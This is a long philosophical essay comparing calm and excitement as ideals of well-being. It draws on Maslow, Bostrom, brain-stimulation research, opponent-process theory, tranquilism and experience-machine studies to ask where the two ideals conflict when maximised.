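Abraham Maslow studied peak experiences by asking people about the most wonderful moments of their lives, such as those involving love, music or sudden insight. He interviewed about 80 people, collected written answers from 190 college students, and combined the responses into one description. People at a peak felt whole and absorbed, lost track of time, and often felt that the moment was valuable enough to justify itself. But Maslow asked only about the best moments and merged the answers, so his description cannot show how common peaks are or whether having more of them would improve a life.

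Maslow worried that people who chase peak experiences may need stronger and stronger triggers to reach them. Shortly before he died in 1970, and after a serious heart attack, he wrote about what he called the plateau experience, which is serene rather than climactic and which people have more control over. One of his examples is a mother who sits quietly for hours and watches her baby play. He thought people could learn to live in this state through long effort, whereas peaks mostly come by surprise.

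He didn't take back what he had said about peaks. His age and illness may have made a gentler state more attractive, or he may have learned something about peaks that younger enthusiasts had missed. Either way, the plateau is hard to assign to one ideal because it has the wonder of a peak without the high arousal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) hopes for much higher peaks. In *Letter from Utopia*, he writes to present-day humans as a possible future being. The being asks them to remember their best moment and says it was only a hint of what is possible. It explains that such moments fade because people are "not built for lasting bliss", and admits that the return of ordinary life can even be a relief.

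The being recommends three changes through technology: defeating ageing and other causes of death, expanding the mind, and raising well-being. Every second in its world is so good that it would overwhelm a mind like ours, so its makers first increased the mind's capacity. It has also lived many human lives, including some in slums, in sweatshops and in an empty home on long afternoons. The being therefore promises intense happiness, a vast total of it, and novelty. Enough resources might make all three possible together, but a designer with too few would have to choose between them.

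Much of what the letter describes would also appeal to people who love calm. Its examples of bliss include a prayer and a conversation on a terrace at night. The being says that "pleasure" separates boredom from thrill, but pleasure is a matter of valence, and the being never says that the pleasure must involve high arousal. It also says that words like "bliss" describe human experience and barely apply to what it feels, so readers cannot tell how aroused it is.

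Bostrom hopes that minds like this could exist but offers no evidence that they could. The being who writes the letter warns that all emotions have a function, so removing suffering carelessly could also damage the capacity for joy. It advises people to go slowly with paradise-engineering until they are wise enough to do it properly.

### Rats and people with a button

The nearest thing to unlimited excitement in a laboratory is electrical stimulation of the brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief electric pulses through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The septal area is a region deep in the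 front of the brain.

In the later method that Olds describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), a rat stood in a small box with a pedal, and each press sent a current to its brain for up to half a second. Rats whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. With the current on, rats pressed at least 200 times an hour, and as often as 7,000 times, or almost twice a second, when it went to the most effective sites in the brain. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and carried on at the same rate.

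Olds also tested how much pain the rats would endure to reach a lever by making them cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly strong shocks. Well-fed rats endured much more pain for the brain current than rats that had not eaten for a day endured for food.

At the time, many psychologists thought that reward was just the relief of some need or irritation. Olds's results counted against this, because the rats worked for extra stimulation without any obvious need for it. In an early sample of 76 brain sites, the rats sought the current at 36 and avoided it at 11. This gives some hope that excitement can be more than the repeated relief of a need. But a rat's presses show only that it will press again, and the stimulation itself might create a need that more stimulation then relieves.

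One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the pedal about 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours, so it seems to have had enough. But rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region lower in the brain, pressed for as long as they physically could.

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of research on a bundle of fibres running through this region, reports that rats may press until they drop from exhaustion. It also relays an unpublished account of a monkey that would not let go of the device controlling its stimulation. The experimenter could not pry it loose, so a mechanic at their air-force base used a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to pull it away.

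Rats that could choose between the current and food sometimes starved. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats received continuous stimulation of the same fibre bundle for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. The study presents this as a clear refutation of the idea that the reward overrides the need to eat. That goes too far, because the experimenters controlled the current and the rats never had to choose between pressing a lever and eating. The result does suggest that much of the danger came from having to press the lever, which a designer could avoid by delivering the current automatically.

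Unlike rats, a few people with similar electrodes have described what they felt. The best-known is patient B-19, whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated at Tulane University around 1970. He was a 24-year-old gay man in police custody for possessing marijuana, and Heath tried to use the electrodes to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 stimulated his own septal region 1,200 times in three hours, about once every nine seconds. On two other occasions he did it 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested whenever someone took the button away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

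Moan and Heath (1972), in a paper on the same patient, also list relaxation and confidence among his responses, so his state was not pure high arousal. The evidence is also poor. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into his data, and the patient, who was in custody, had reasons to please his doctor.

People may also press a stimulation button for reasons other than pleasure, as *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* concluded from two patients who stimulated some brain regions at a high rate. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who wore a small stimulator for seventeen weeks, with a counter that recorded which buttons he pressed. He used the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as though he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt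 impatient and anxious.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain, to treat chronic pain. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), the current gave her erotic sensations but no orgasm. At her worst she used the stimulator all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She tampered with the device to get more current, and the finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. Several times she begged someone to limit her access to it, and each time she soon demanded it back. Later she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

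The researchers measured a rise in glucose use on both sides of her brain during stimulation, so the current had widespread physical effects. They conclude in their abstract that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single patient shows that this can happen, but not how often. If a designer counted each of her presses as a peak, her life would be among the most exciting on record. She asked for the stimulation to stop and also for it to continue, so her own wishes don't settle whether it was a good life.

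### Wanting more than one enjoys

Her case is easier to understand if wanting something and liking it depend on different parts of the brain, as the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued for decades. They restate their theory in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026). Brain systems that use the chemical dopamine produce a strong pull towards a reward, especially when something brings it to mind, while other circuits produce the pleasure of having it. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems more sensitive for years, so they want the drug more and more but like it no better than before, or even less.

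Robinson and Berridge wrote the 2026 paper because critics doubt that their theory applies to opioids such as heroin. The critics' evidence includes a brain-imaging study in which people addicted to heroin took 50 milligrams of it and felt euphoric, but the scans showed no rise in dopamine. The critics conclude that dopamine has little to do with heroin addiction. The study is relevant to the excitement ideal because the participants seem to have felt pleasure without a rise in dopamine, which Robinson and Berridge link to wanting.

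Robinson and Berridge are cautious about this result. The participants were long-term users on methadone, scanned only 24 hours after a dose, when tolerance could have hidden an effect. The scans are also insensitive. In another study, morphine changed the scan reading by only 8 or 9 percent, but earlier work suggests that such a small change could mean dopamine had risen about fivefold. They accept that few human studies of this kind exist and that the results partly conflict. The scans alone therefore neither prove nor refute the separation of wanting from liking, which is also supported by other evidence.

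Brain stimulation can probably produce liking as well as wanting. The systematic review *Rewiring reward in addiction* includes a report of heroin-dependent patients who felt intense, heroin-like euphoria when surgeons stimulated their brains during an operation.

If the theory is right, a designer who judged excitement by how eagerly a mind came back for more might fill a world with minds that pressed a lever twice a second and enjoyed almost none of it. They would look more enthusiastic than any human being. To avoid this mistake, she would need some way to measure liking directly, but the usual signs of liking in people, such as what they choose and what they ask for, are also signs of wanting.

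### Turning up the voltage

Doctors today adjust brain stimulators in small steps and ask patients how each setting feels. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives more detail. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

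| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him close to normal on both scales. The next day he came back and asked to be a "little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought people need room for their mood to rise and fall.

At 5 volts, ecstasy and anxiety rose together. Someone who wanted only the highest peak might still have chosen 5 volts, while someone who wanted pleasure without fear would have chosen 4. The patient had already given the highest possible rating at 4 volts, so his ratings could not show whether 5 volts felt even better apart from the anxiety.

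Synofzik and his colleagues conclude that the benefits of stimulation come in degrees and that changing the stimulation setting can turn healthy pleasure into hypomania or mania. Even so, they find no convincing objection in principle to giving healthy people this kind of happiness. They object on practical grounds, because the risks are severe, the cost is high, and there is little evidence that it would do anyone good.

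Hypomania is a milder form of mania, with high spirits and energy that other people may find unusual. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had hypomanic phases lasting about two days after a change in stimulation settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, but two found their energy and good mood a bit too much. Such short phases are weak evidence about whether years in that state would be good, and people who have lived with severe anxiety may welcome almost any change.

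The effects also depend on which part of the brain is stimulated. Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, told Frank that his team had never seen hypomania in patients whose medial forebrain bundle they stimulated, the same fibres that rats work so hard to stimulate. When they turned the current up too far, the worst that patients felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

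The neurologist Helen Mayberg stimulates a different brain area to relieve depression. Her first patient reported "a sudden feeling of great, great calm". Mayberg thinks stimulating the reward system would lead people to demand more and more current. She and Schläpfer are professional rivals on this question, and neither had tested what healthy people would do if they controlled the current themselves.

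Full mania is the closest natural example of excitement without limit. Psychiatrists diagnose it when someone has an abnormally high or irritable mood and abnormally high energy for at least a week, along with symptoms such as racing thoughts, very little sleep and reckless spending. In her memoir *An Unquiet Mind*, the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, describes highs that began with quick, brilliant ideas and great confidence. Then the ideas came too fast to follow, and she became irritable, confused and frightened. For years she resisted taking lithium, partly because she missed the early stage of these highs.

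Her account may mean that excitement itself turns bad beyond a certain strength. Or the strength may have been harmless, and the damage may have come from lost sleep and poor judgement, which a designer could prevent. We can't tell from reports by people with mania which reading is right, because they experience all of these together. The 5-volt setting gives some support to the first reading, since the man's anxiety came back within minutes, too soon for lost sleep to explain it. But the anxiety might also have come from a quirk of the nerve fibres near his electrode.

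### Highs that wear off

Even a pleasure that never turns into fear may fade. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain counters every strong feeling with an opposite one. In their theory, the opposing feeling starts late, lasts longer than its cause and grows stronger with repetition. With repeated doses, a drug user's high therefore shrinks, and the low that follows grows until it is the larger of the two.

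A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this does to someone who wants as much pleasure as possible. Suppose that the brain gets used to a stimulus by moving its baseline halfway towards it every hour:

pleasure = stimulus − baseline

next baseline = baseline + ½ × pleasure

| Hour | Stimulus | Baseline | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
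| 4 | 0 | 8.75 | −8.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.4 | −4.4 |

The first three hours add up to 17.5. The low that follows also adds up to 17.5 by the time it has faded, so the total is zero. Each hour of pleasure or displeasure moves the baseline by half as much, so pleasure and displeasure cancel out under any pattern of stimulation that ends with the baseline where it began. A stimulus that stayed at 10 forever would avoid the low, but its total would never quite reach 20. To feel 10 every hour, the person would need a stimulus of 10, then 15, then 20, then 25, and so on without limit.

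With a brain like this, someone who wanted the greatest total pleasure would fail once they had to come down, but someone who wanted one high peak, or many peaks with long rests between them, would do much better. Real brains are less tidy, and Solomon and Corbit did not claim that highs and lows cancel exactly. Some of Olds's rats also complicate this account, because they pressed at the same rate for an hour a day over months without any sign of tolerance. Perhaps the current bypassed whatever normally causes tolerance, or perhaps the rats kept wanting the current after they stopped liking it.

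Solomon and Corbit's theory also applies when the first feeling is unpleasant. They cite reports that parachutists are usually terrified on their first jump and look stunned when they land. After many jumps, the fear shrinks to a tense eagerness, and the feeling after landing grows into elation that can last for hours. On their account, the elation is the brain's opposite response to the fear, so a designer who removed the fear would lose the elation too, unless she found another way to produce it.

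### Without craving, contrast or risk

Tolerance comes from how brains adapt, and a designer could in principle switch it off. In the invented example, pleasure would stay at 10 for ever if the baseline never moved. Better engineering might also remove exhaustion, anxiety at high settings and the gap between wanting and liking, although nobody knows whether one mind could have all these changes. If it could, three things that usually come with excitement would be optional, and it is not clear that excitement would survive without them.

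The first is craving. If wanting and liking are separate, a designer could build a mind that loved every moment and felt no need for the next one. This mind would be perfect by Gloor's standard, and it would avoid the fate of Portenoy's patient. But ordinary excitement is often about something that has not happened yet, such as a holiday or a possible goal in a match. A mind with no pull towards the future could be euphoric and still never look forward to anything. Gloor doesn't count happy anticipation as craving, though, so his ideal mind could keep it.

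Whether excitement needs contrast depends on what the word means. If it means a high level of pleasant activation, a mind could have it without a break. If it means a rise above what is usual, permanent excitement is impossible by definition, even for an improved brain, because whatever is permanent becomes usual. Someone designing a mind around the second meaning would have to include quiet periods, but would value them only because they make the next rise possible, roughly as Callicles would value a jar's emptying only because the jar can then be refilled.

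Bostrom's letter seems to use the first meaning, since every second in its world is wonderful. Such a mind might find its state unremarkable because it has no worse day to compare it to, and still feel as good as Bostrom describes. An outside observer might not know whether to call that mind thrilled or serene.

Roller coasters make people feel in danger even when they know they are safe, and a designer with unlimited power could make that feeling stronger without ever hurting anyone. But some excitement depends on a real chance of losing. A tennis player might enjoy a match less if she learned that the designer had arranged for her to win, however tense it had felt. To keep this kind of excitement, the designer would have to let some outcomes happen without interfering, including bad ones, and then decide how bad they could be.

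Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* makes a related point about boredom and meaning. A society that could edit brains could easily make everything feel meaningful, since people already call drug trips and mystical visions the most meaningful experiences of their lives. The remaining worry is that such feelings would be wrong or contemptible, however pleasant. The review compares this to cheating and notes that some people would insist on a solution that doesn't cheat.

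These people have noticed a gap in the excitement ideal. If only the amount of excitement matters, it makes no difference what the excitement is about, and a designer would choose the easiest source, which could well be a current in the right part of the brain. A climber who refused the current and asked for a mountain, even if it was slightly less exciting, would be using some standard besides excitement. She might care about skill, or about seeing the real view from the top, but a designer who knew only that she loved excitement couldn't tell which.

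The amount of excitement has no natural limit either. For Epicurus, someone free of pain and fear has reached the top, but someone who wants the highest peak has no such end point. If she reaches 1,000 on some scale of excitement, a designer with more power could offer 2,000, and by her own standard she should take it. She need not *feel* dissatisfied, because the designer could have removed all craving, and she might be enjoying herself far more than any human being has. But her ideal would still give her a reason to use whatever resources she could get to go higher, including those that other people wanted for something else.

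## On which choices do the two ideals give opposite answers?

Someone who always has a reason to seek a higher peak would use unlimited power very differently from someone who wants nothing more, but the two might still agree on everyday choices such as going to bed on time. To find where they disagree, we can compare how each would make the same choices, first as they arise in ordinary life and then in forms that mostly only a designer of minds could offer.

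The two ideals agree on a choice if people who hold them can accept the same option. When the two sides pick different options, we can compare each pick with something ordinary, such as the life of Oishi's father or, for smaller choices, one of his better evenings. If each side rates the other's pick about as high as that or higher, they only have different favourites. If either side rates the other's pick far below it, the choice is a reversal.

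| Mild choice | Result | Extreme choice | Result | Calm means | Excitement means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet evening or a party | Different favourites | Permanent serenity or permanent elation | Reversal | Quiet pleasure | Pleasant high arousal |
| A good night's sleep or none | Agreement | Endless dreamless sleep or waking life | Reversal | No craving | Pleasant high arousal |
| A warm bed or a sunrise | Different favourites | A warm bed or two hours of ecstasy, soon forgotten | Different favourites | No craving | The highest peak |
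| A drug that dulls the urge to smoke, or no drug | Agreement | A drug that ends all wanting, or no drug | Reversal | No craving | Looking forward to things |
| A gentle ride or a roller coaster | Different favourites | Safety or a supreme thrill with a 1 in 10 risk of death | Different favourites | No pain or fear | The highest peak |
| A favourite cottage or somewhere new | Different favourites | One perfect moment repeated or endless novelty | Reversal | No pain or fear | Novelty |
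| Having a child or not | Reversal, usually hidden | Billions of new happy minds or none | Reversal | No craving | The greatest total |

The last two columns give the senses of "calm" and "excitement" that produce these results. Other senses sometimes produce different ones.

### Serenity, elation and sleep

Judging by the kind of life they say they prefer, most people lean towards the quiet evening. WTOP's *Prefer a calm or exciting life?* (2021) reports that in a 2020 poll covering 116 countries and territories, 72 percent of adults preferred a calm life to an exciting one, although they could also answer "both". Gallup reports that calm led by at least 15 percentage points in 114 of the 116 places. NYU School of Global Public Health's *Is Your Life in Balance?* (2023) gives a similar figure, more than 74 percent, from over 140 countries. But presumably most people, whichever life they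 prefer, accept some invitations and don't mind some evenings at home.

Someone who wants pleasant high arousal would rank permanent serenity below an ordinary life like Yoshi's, which includes softball and the dance festival. Someone who wants quiet pleasure would rank permanent elation below Yoshi's life too, because he has the hot springs and the elated mind has no quiet pleasure at all. Both would judge these extremes less harshly if they also valued pleasantness at any level of arousal, since the serene and elated minds feel good all the time.

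If calm means freedom from craving, the conflict disappears. A tranquilist thinks an elated mind is perfect as long as it contains no craving, so she could accept the excitement lover's choice without giving up anything she values. But someone who prizes equanimity would first ask how the elated mind would cope if the elation stopped.

Both ideals recommend a good night's sleep, since tiredness makes people dull at a party and restless at home. But they may value sleep for different reasons. In *The Value of Sleeping*, Protasi (2025) imagines a pill that gives people all the health benefits of sleep while they stay awake. She argues against taking it, partly because of the intimacy that comes with sleep and the value of retreating from consciousness. Someone who loves excitement would probably take the pill, which would give a person who sleeps eight hours a night 50% more waking time.

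Endless dreamless sleep contains no excitement, so someone whose ideal is excitement would rank it below almost any life. A tranquilist who extends her theory to unconsciousness would rank it alongside the best lives. Gloor mentions, in another context, that sleeping pills can make people feel content, yet they rarely fight off sleep to prolong the feeling. This suggests that people can be in a good state without wanting it to continue. However, people who drift off contentedly expect to wake up, so their behaviour is weak evidence about sleep that never ends.

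Someone who values calm as a quiet pleasure would also refuse endless sleep, because she would feel nothing while asleep. On this choice she agrees with the person who values excitement and disagrees with others who value calm.

### An offer at three in the morning

In Gloor's own test case, a man lies half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. He isn't thirsty, the room is neither too hot nor too cold, and he doesn't have to get up soon. He learns that he can have the most intense pleasure of his life if he leaves his blankets and walks through the cold for a minute. The pleasure will last two hours, and then he will go back to sleep and wake up with no memory of it.

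Gloor thinks the man might accept because he has the goal of experiencing a lot of pleasure over his lifetime, or because he imagines the pleasure until he craves it. If neither applies, Gloor sees nothing wrong with staying in bed, but a hedonist would say the man has missed something good, whether or not he minds.

By tranquilism alone, staying in bed is slightly better than walking through the cold to the ecstasy. The bed and the two hours of ecstasy are both free of craving, which tranquilism counts as perfect, but the minute in the cold probably contains a craving to be warm again. The offer itself can change this result if it makes the man lie awake wondering what he is missing. He then has a craving in bed too, and the walk may be the quickest way to end it. Falling asleep would work just as well, though never hearing about the offer would have been better than either.

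If the excitement ideal means seeking the highest peak or the greatest total of excitement, the man should go. If it means a psychologically rich life, as Oishi defines it, he could reasonably stay in bed, because an experience he completely forgets will hardly change his perspective.

Whether forgetting should count against the offer depends partly on what people value. Mogilner and Norton (2018), in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, asked 1,145 Americans whether they would rather feel happy during a period or when they looked back on it. When the period was their whole life, 79 percent chose to feel happy at the time, but only 49 percent did when it was their next hour. The length of the period made no significant difference to participants in China and Japan. So perhaps half of the Americans would strongly mind forgetting the two hours. But the question forced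 them to choose between two good things, so their answers don't show that a forgotten pleasure is worthless to them.

The evidence about pain is more direct. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) described two treatments for an invented disease, one with an hour of intense pain that patients would remember and one with ten hours that they would permanently forget. When the treatment was still to come, only 19 of 163 participants preferred the ten forgotten hours. Most people therefore don't think that forgetting cancels a future pain, though some may have chosen the single hour to avoid dreading ten. If pleasure works the same way, which this study didn't test, someone who loves excitement should get out of bed even for pleasure they will forget.

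Suppose the offer comes every night for sixty years. Accepting each time would mean a total of about fifteen days of walking in the cold and five years of ecstasy. A strict tranquilist would still decline, though by her standard the only harm in accepting would be those fifteen days. An excitement lover who declined would give up five years of the best feelings she could have, but would still have an ordinary life. Even at this scale, each would think the other had chosen badly, but not that the result was terrible.

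### Wanting, danger and repetition

A drug that dulls the urge to smoke should suit both ideals. A smoker who takes it can sit quietly for longer and enjoy a whole concert without going outside to smoke. If Robinson and Berridge are right that wanting something can grow stronger than liking it, an excitement lover has good reason to reduce some of her wanting.

Gloor thinks that optimism about their goals can drive people in highly motivated periods, with a restlessness that feels good. A drug that ended only cravings could leave this restlessness alone, but one that ended all wanting would remove it. Tranquilism gives no reason to object to the second drug, because it is concerned only with cravings.

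Someone who takes excitement to mean looking forward to things would then have no excitement left, and by her own standard she would be worse off than Yoshi in the week before the festival. But someone who only wants pleasant high arousal could take the drug and let somebody else arrange exciting experiences for her.

The two ideals seem to conflict most clearly over a thrill that carries a real risk of death, though this depends heavily on what people count as a gain or a loss. Someone who wants the highest peak of happiness should accept a 1 in 10 risk of death if nothing else could match the thrill. An Epicurean would refuse because of the fear. But Epicurus thought death was nothing to us, so by her own doctrine the main harm in accepting is a few hours of fear.

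Someone who wants the greatest total excitement has more to lose. If she gets the thrill whether or not she survives, she should accept only when:

value of the thrill > risk of death × excitement in the rest of her life

Suppose the thrill is worth 500 units and the rest of her life 10,000. She should accept only a risk below 5 percent, so she refuses this one and agrees with the Epicurean. If a designer then gives her a future worth a billion units, she should refuse the same thrill unless the risk is below one in two million. The more exciting her future, the more carefully she has to protect it, and eventually she may be more cautious than anyone who just wanted a quiet life.

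When choosing a holiday, someone who values calm would tend to return to a favourite cottage, while someone who values excitement would go somewhere new. People who always pick somewhere new may be making a mistake by their own standards. In seven studies with 3,356 participants, O'Brien (2019) found that people enjoyed many repeated experiences more than others expected, though the first time was often more intense. One reason is that on a second visit, to a large museum for example, people notice things they missed on the first.

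That reason doesn't apply to one perfect moment repeated exactly, forever. An Epicurean could still be satisfied with it, since she thinks variety doesn't increase painless pleasure. She would dislike endless novelty because it would eventually include illness and fear. Someone who wants novelty would count the repeated moment as a single experience and rank it below a year on Yoshi's farm.

People who hold the excitement ideal are just as divided. Someone who wants the greatest total should choose to repeat a thrilling moment if the thrill never fades. She and the Epicurean could choose the same machine and disagree only about which moment it should repeat.

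### New minds

The two ideals conflict on whether to have a child. Any child will have cravings, and under tranquilism nothing the child feels can make up for them. Someone who wants the greatest total excitement would count the child's excitement, at a birthday party for example, as a gain. In practice, couples rarely consult either ideal and decide by their own wishes.

The two ideals conflict much more obviously when someone has the power to create minds. An empty world has no excitement, the lowest possible total, so a person who wants the most total excitement should create as many happy minds as she can. A strict tranquilist would see each new mind only as another opportunity for craving.

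Alexander makes a similar point about utilitarianism in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He thinks it works well as long as creating and destroying people is hard. Once this becomes easy, utilitarianism splits into one version that favours making more people and another that opposes it, and he finds both awful.

However, the dispute over new minds has little to do with arousal. Someone who values quiet pleasure and wants as much of it as possible in total would also want billions of minds, though serene ones. Someone who values excitement but wants only the highest possible peak would need just one mind.

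### What both extremes leave out

A permanently serene mind and a permanently elated one feel different, but they can be equally isolated. If only the feeling counts, neither mind needs to know anything true or do anything, and a designer has no reason to give either one a friend when she could produce the warmth of company directly. In ordinary life, these things come with the feeling, as old friends came with Yoshi's calm and a marriage came with his son's excitement.

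In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines scientists who can give someone any experience she wants while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She might think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and she would not know she was in the tank. Nozick thinks people would refuse to spend their lives there because they want more than the feeling of doing things. They want to do them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. He says a person who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind, because he is not any particular kind of person.

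Nozick anticipates the reply that a better machine could fix each of these problems. A "transformation machine" could first make a person brave, and a "result machine" could produce whatever effects her actions would have had in the world. He still thinks something is missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them. In a 1989 version of the argument, he adds that people want to share reality with others.

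The machine could supply calm as easily as excitement. Nozick's examples of a happy but empty life include "mindless pleasures or bovine contentment", which are fairly close to the two extremes, and he finds both superficial. He quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Gloor replies that the fool doesn't notice anything missing. Nozick and Gloor disagree about whether someone can lose something she will never miss, and a lover of either calm or excitement could take either side.

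Experiments can at least show what people object to when they refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2014 study in which the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original offer to participants, and a 2018 study in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine with a pill. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested whether personal relationships explain the refusals.

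| Study | Chose the basic machine | Chose the changed version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | 16% | 55% | Clearer wording, and a choice on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | 29% | 53% | A pill instead of a machine |
| Weijers, 2018 | 42% | 68% | Family and friends had all entered machines of their own |

The 2014 result suggests that many people refuse Nozick's experience machine for reasons that have little to do with valuing reality. Weijers attributes 16 percentage points of the increase in acceptance to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to reducing status quo bias. Only 82 people answered the final version, though, so its 55 percent acceptance rate is hard to distinguish from an even split.

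De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also argues that refusals may reflect status quo bias and risk aversion. In his earlier experiment, students imagined they were already in a machine and could leave. According to the encyclopedia, only 13 percent chose reality, but this figure seems to come from a version in which they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. They may have stayed to avoid prison, so the figure is poor evidence that they don't care about reality.

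The 2018 study by Weijers separates the feeling from the loss more directly. He asked 140 people in the United States whether they would accept a permanent place in a machine, and told them to ignore how their decision would affect anyone else. He asked another 101 the same question, but added that their family and friends had already entered separate machines, so they would never meet the real people again whatever they chose. Acceptance was 26 points higher in the second group, although the machine offered the same pleasures. A large part of the resistance therefore seems to come from losing particular people, though some participants may also have taken their families' decision as a sign that the machine was a good idea.

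Another of Weijers's results doesn't fit this explanation. People who called their relationships supportive were more likely to accept the machine, after he controlled for their other answers. He tested many such factors without correcting for their number, so this result could be chance.

The pill in Hindriks and Douven's study changes only how a person feels, leaving her friends, knowledge and work as they are. Nearly half of the participants still preferred not to take it. The encyclopedia suggests that the pill raises a different issue, whether feelings suit the situation. A woman who takes it might be delighted at a funeral. These participants may object partly to the feeling itself, even though it is pleasant.

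When two lives are equally pleasant, most people prefer the one in touch with reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked people to choose between two such lives for a stranger, and more than 90 percent chose the real one. But they had no option to answer that the lives were equally good, so someone who cared about reality only enough to break a tie would have given the same answer as someone who cared about little else.

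*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that hedonists take results from variants of the experience machine to show that there is no widespread preference for reality. That conclusion seems too strong. Many people will accept a pleasant illusion if it offers enough in return, but for most of them it has to make up for the loss of other people.

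These experiments are also limited evidence of how people would judge permanent elation or serenity. The machine in Weijers's 2018 study offers "an unpredictable roller-coaster ride of remarkable experiences", with hard decisions and occasional grief. People who would accept that exciting but mixed life might still refuse a single feeling that never changes. Nozick doubts that people want moments of exuberant happiness all the time, because they also want to be moved by a tragedy or absorbed in difficult work. If he is right, people would object to both extremes partly because each excludes other feelings they want, as well as because of what it leaves out of the rest of their lives.

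### An early difference and a later split

The cases only roughly fit the prediction that the two ideals agree when mild and conflict when extreme. In their mild forms, the ideals agree on two of the seven choices, have different favourites on four, and produce a reversal on one, the choice about having a child. In their extreme forms, they produce reversals on five choices and have different favourites on two. The seven choices are not a fair sample, since some are well known because they divide people. A more accurate prediction would be that the ideals differ in taste when mild, and that serious conflicts mostly appear as they become more extreme.

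Imperfect correlation between the ideals fits the offer at three in the morning and the deadly thrill fairly well, because the best choice under one ideal is second-best under the other. The idea that the shared part runs out fits permanent serenity and permanent elation, because both are untroubled states that differ mainly in arousal.

Model splintering fits the most cases. In every row of the table, the two ideals agree if one sense of "calm" or "excitement" is replaced with another familiar sense. Someone who wants quiet pleasure and someone who wants freedom from craving would choose the same bedtime but give opposite answers about endless sleep. A lover of novelty and a lover of intensity might book the same holiday, but the first would be horrified by the endlessly repeated moment that the second would choose. At the extremes, knowing that someone loves calm or excitement is often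 not enough to predict her choice.

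## Does the split lie in the ideals or in the decision to maximise them?

A woman who loves quiet evenings could fairly complain that she wanted an hour with a book after work, not permanent serenity. The designer took her wish as a request for as much calm as possible. If most people who love calm or excitement would make the same complaint, we may learn more from the extreme cases about maximising than about either ideal. People could also object that a person can be calm and thrilled at once, or that a good life needs both feelings at different times.

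### How much happiness would people choose?

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much of several good things they would have if they could choose. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and their second had 5,650 in 27, after they excluded people who failed an attention check.

In five of the questions, participants gave their ideal levels of pleasure, happiness, health, freedom and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100. For pleasure, 100 meant continuous pleasure, and for happiness it meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". The average answers were around 70 to 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness.

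People wanted somewhat less in places where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has had the most influence. In the second study, the average across the five questions was 72 in those places and 78 elsewhere. South Korea had the lowest average, at 64, and Mexico had the highest, at 84, which was still well below the maximum.

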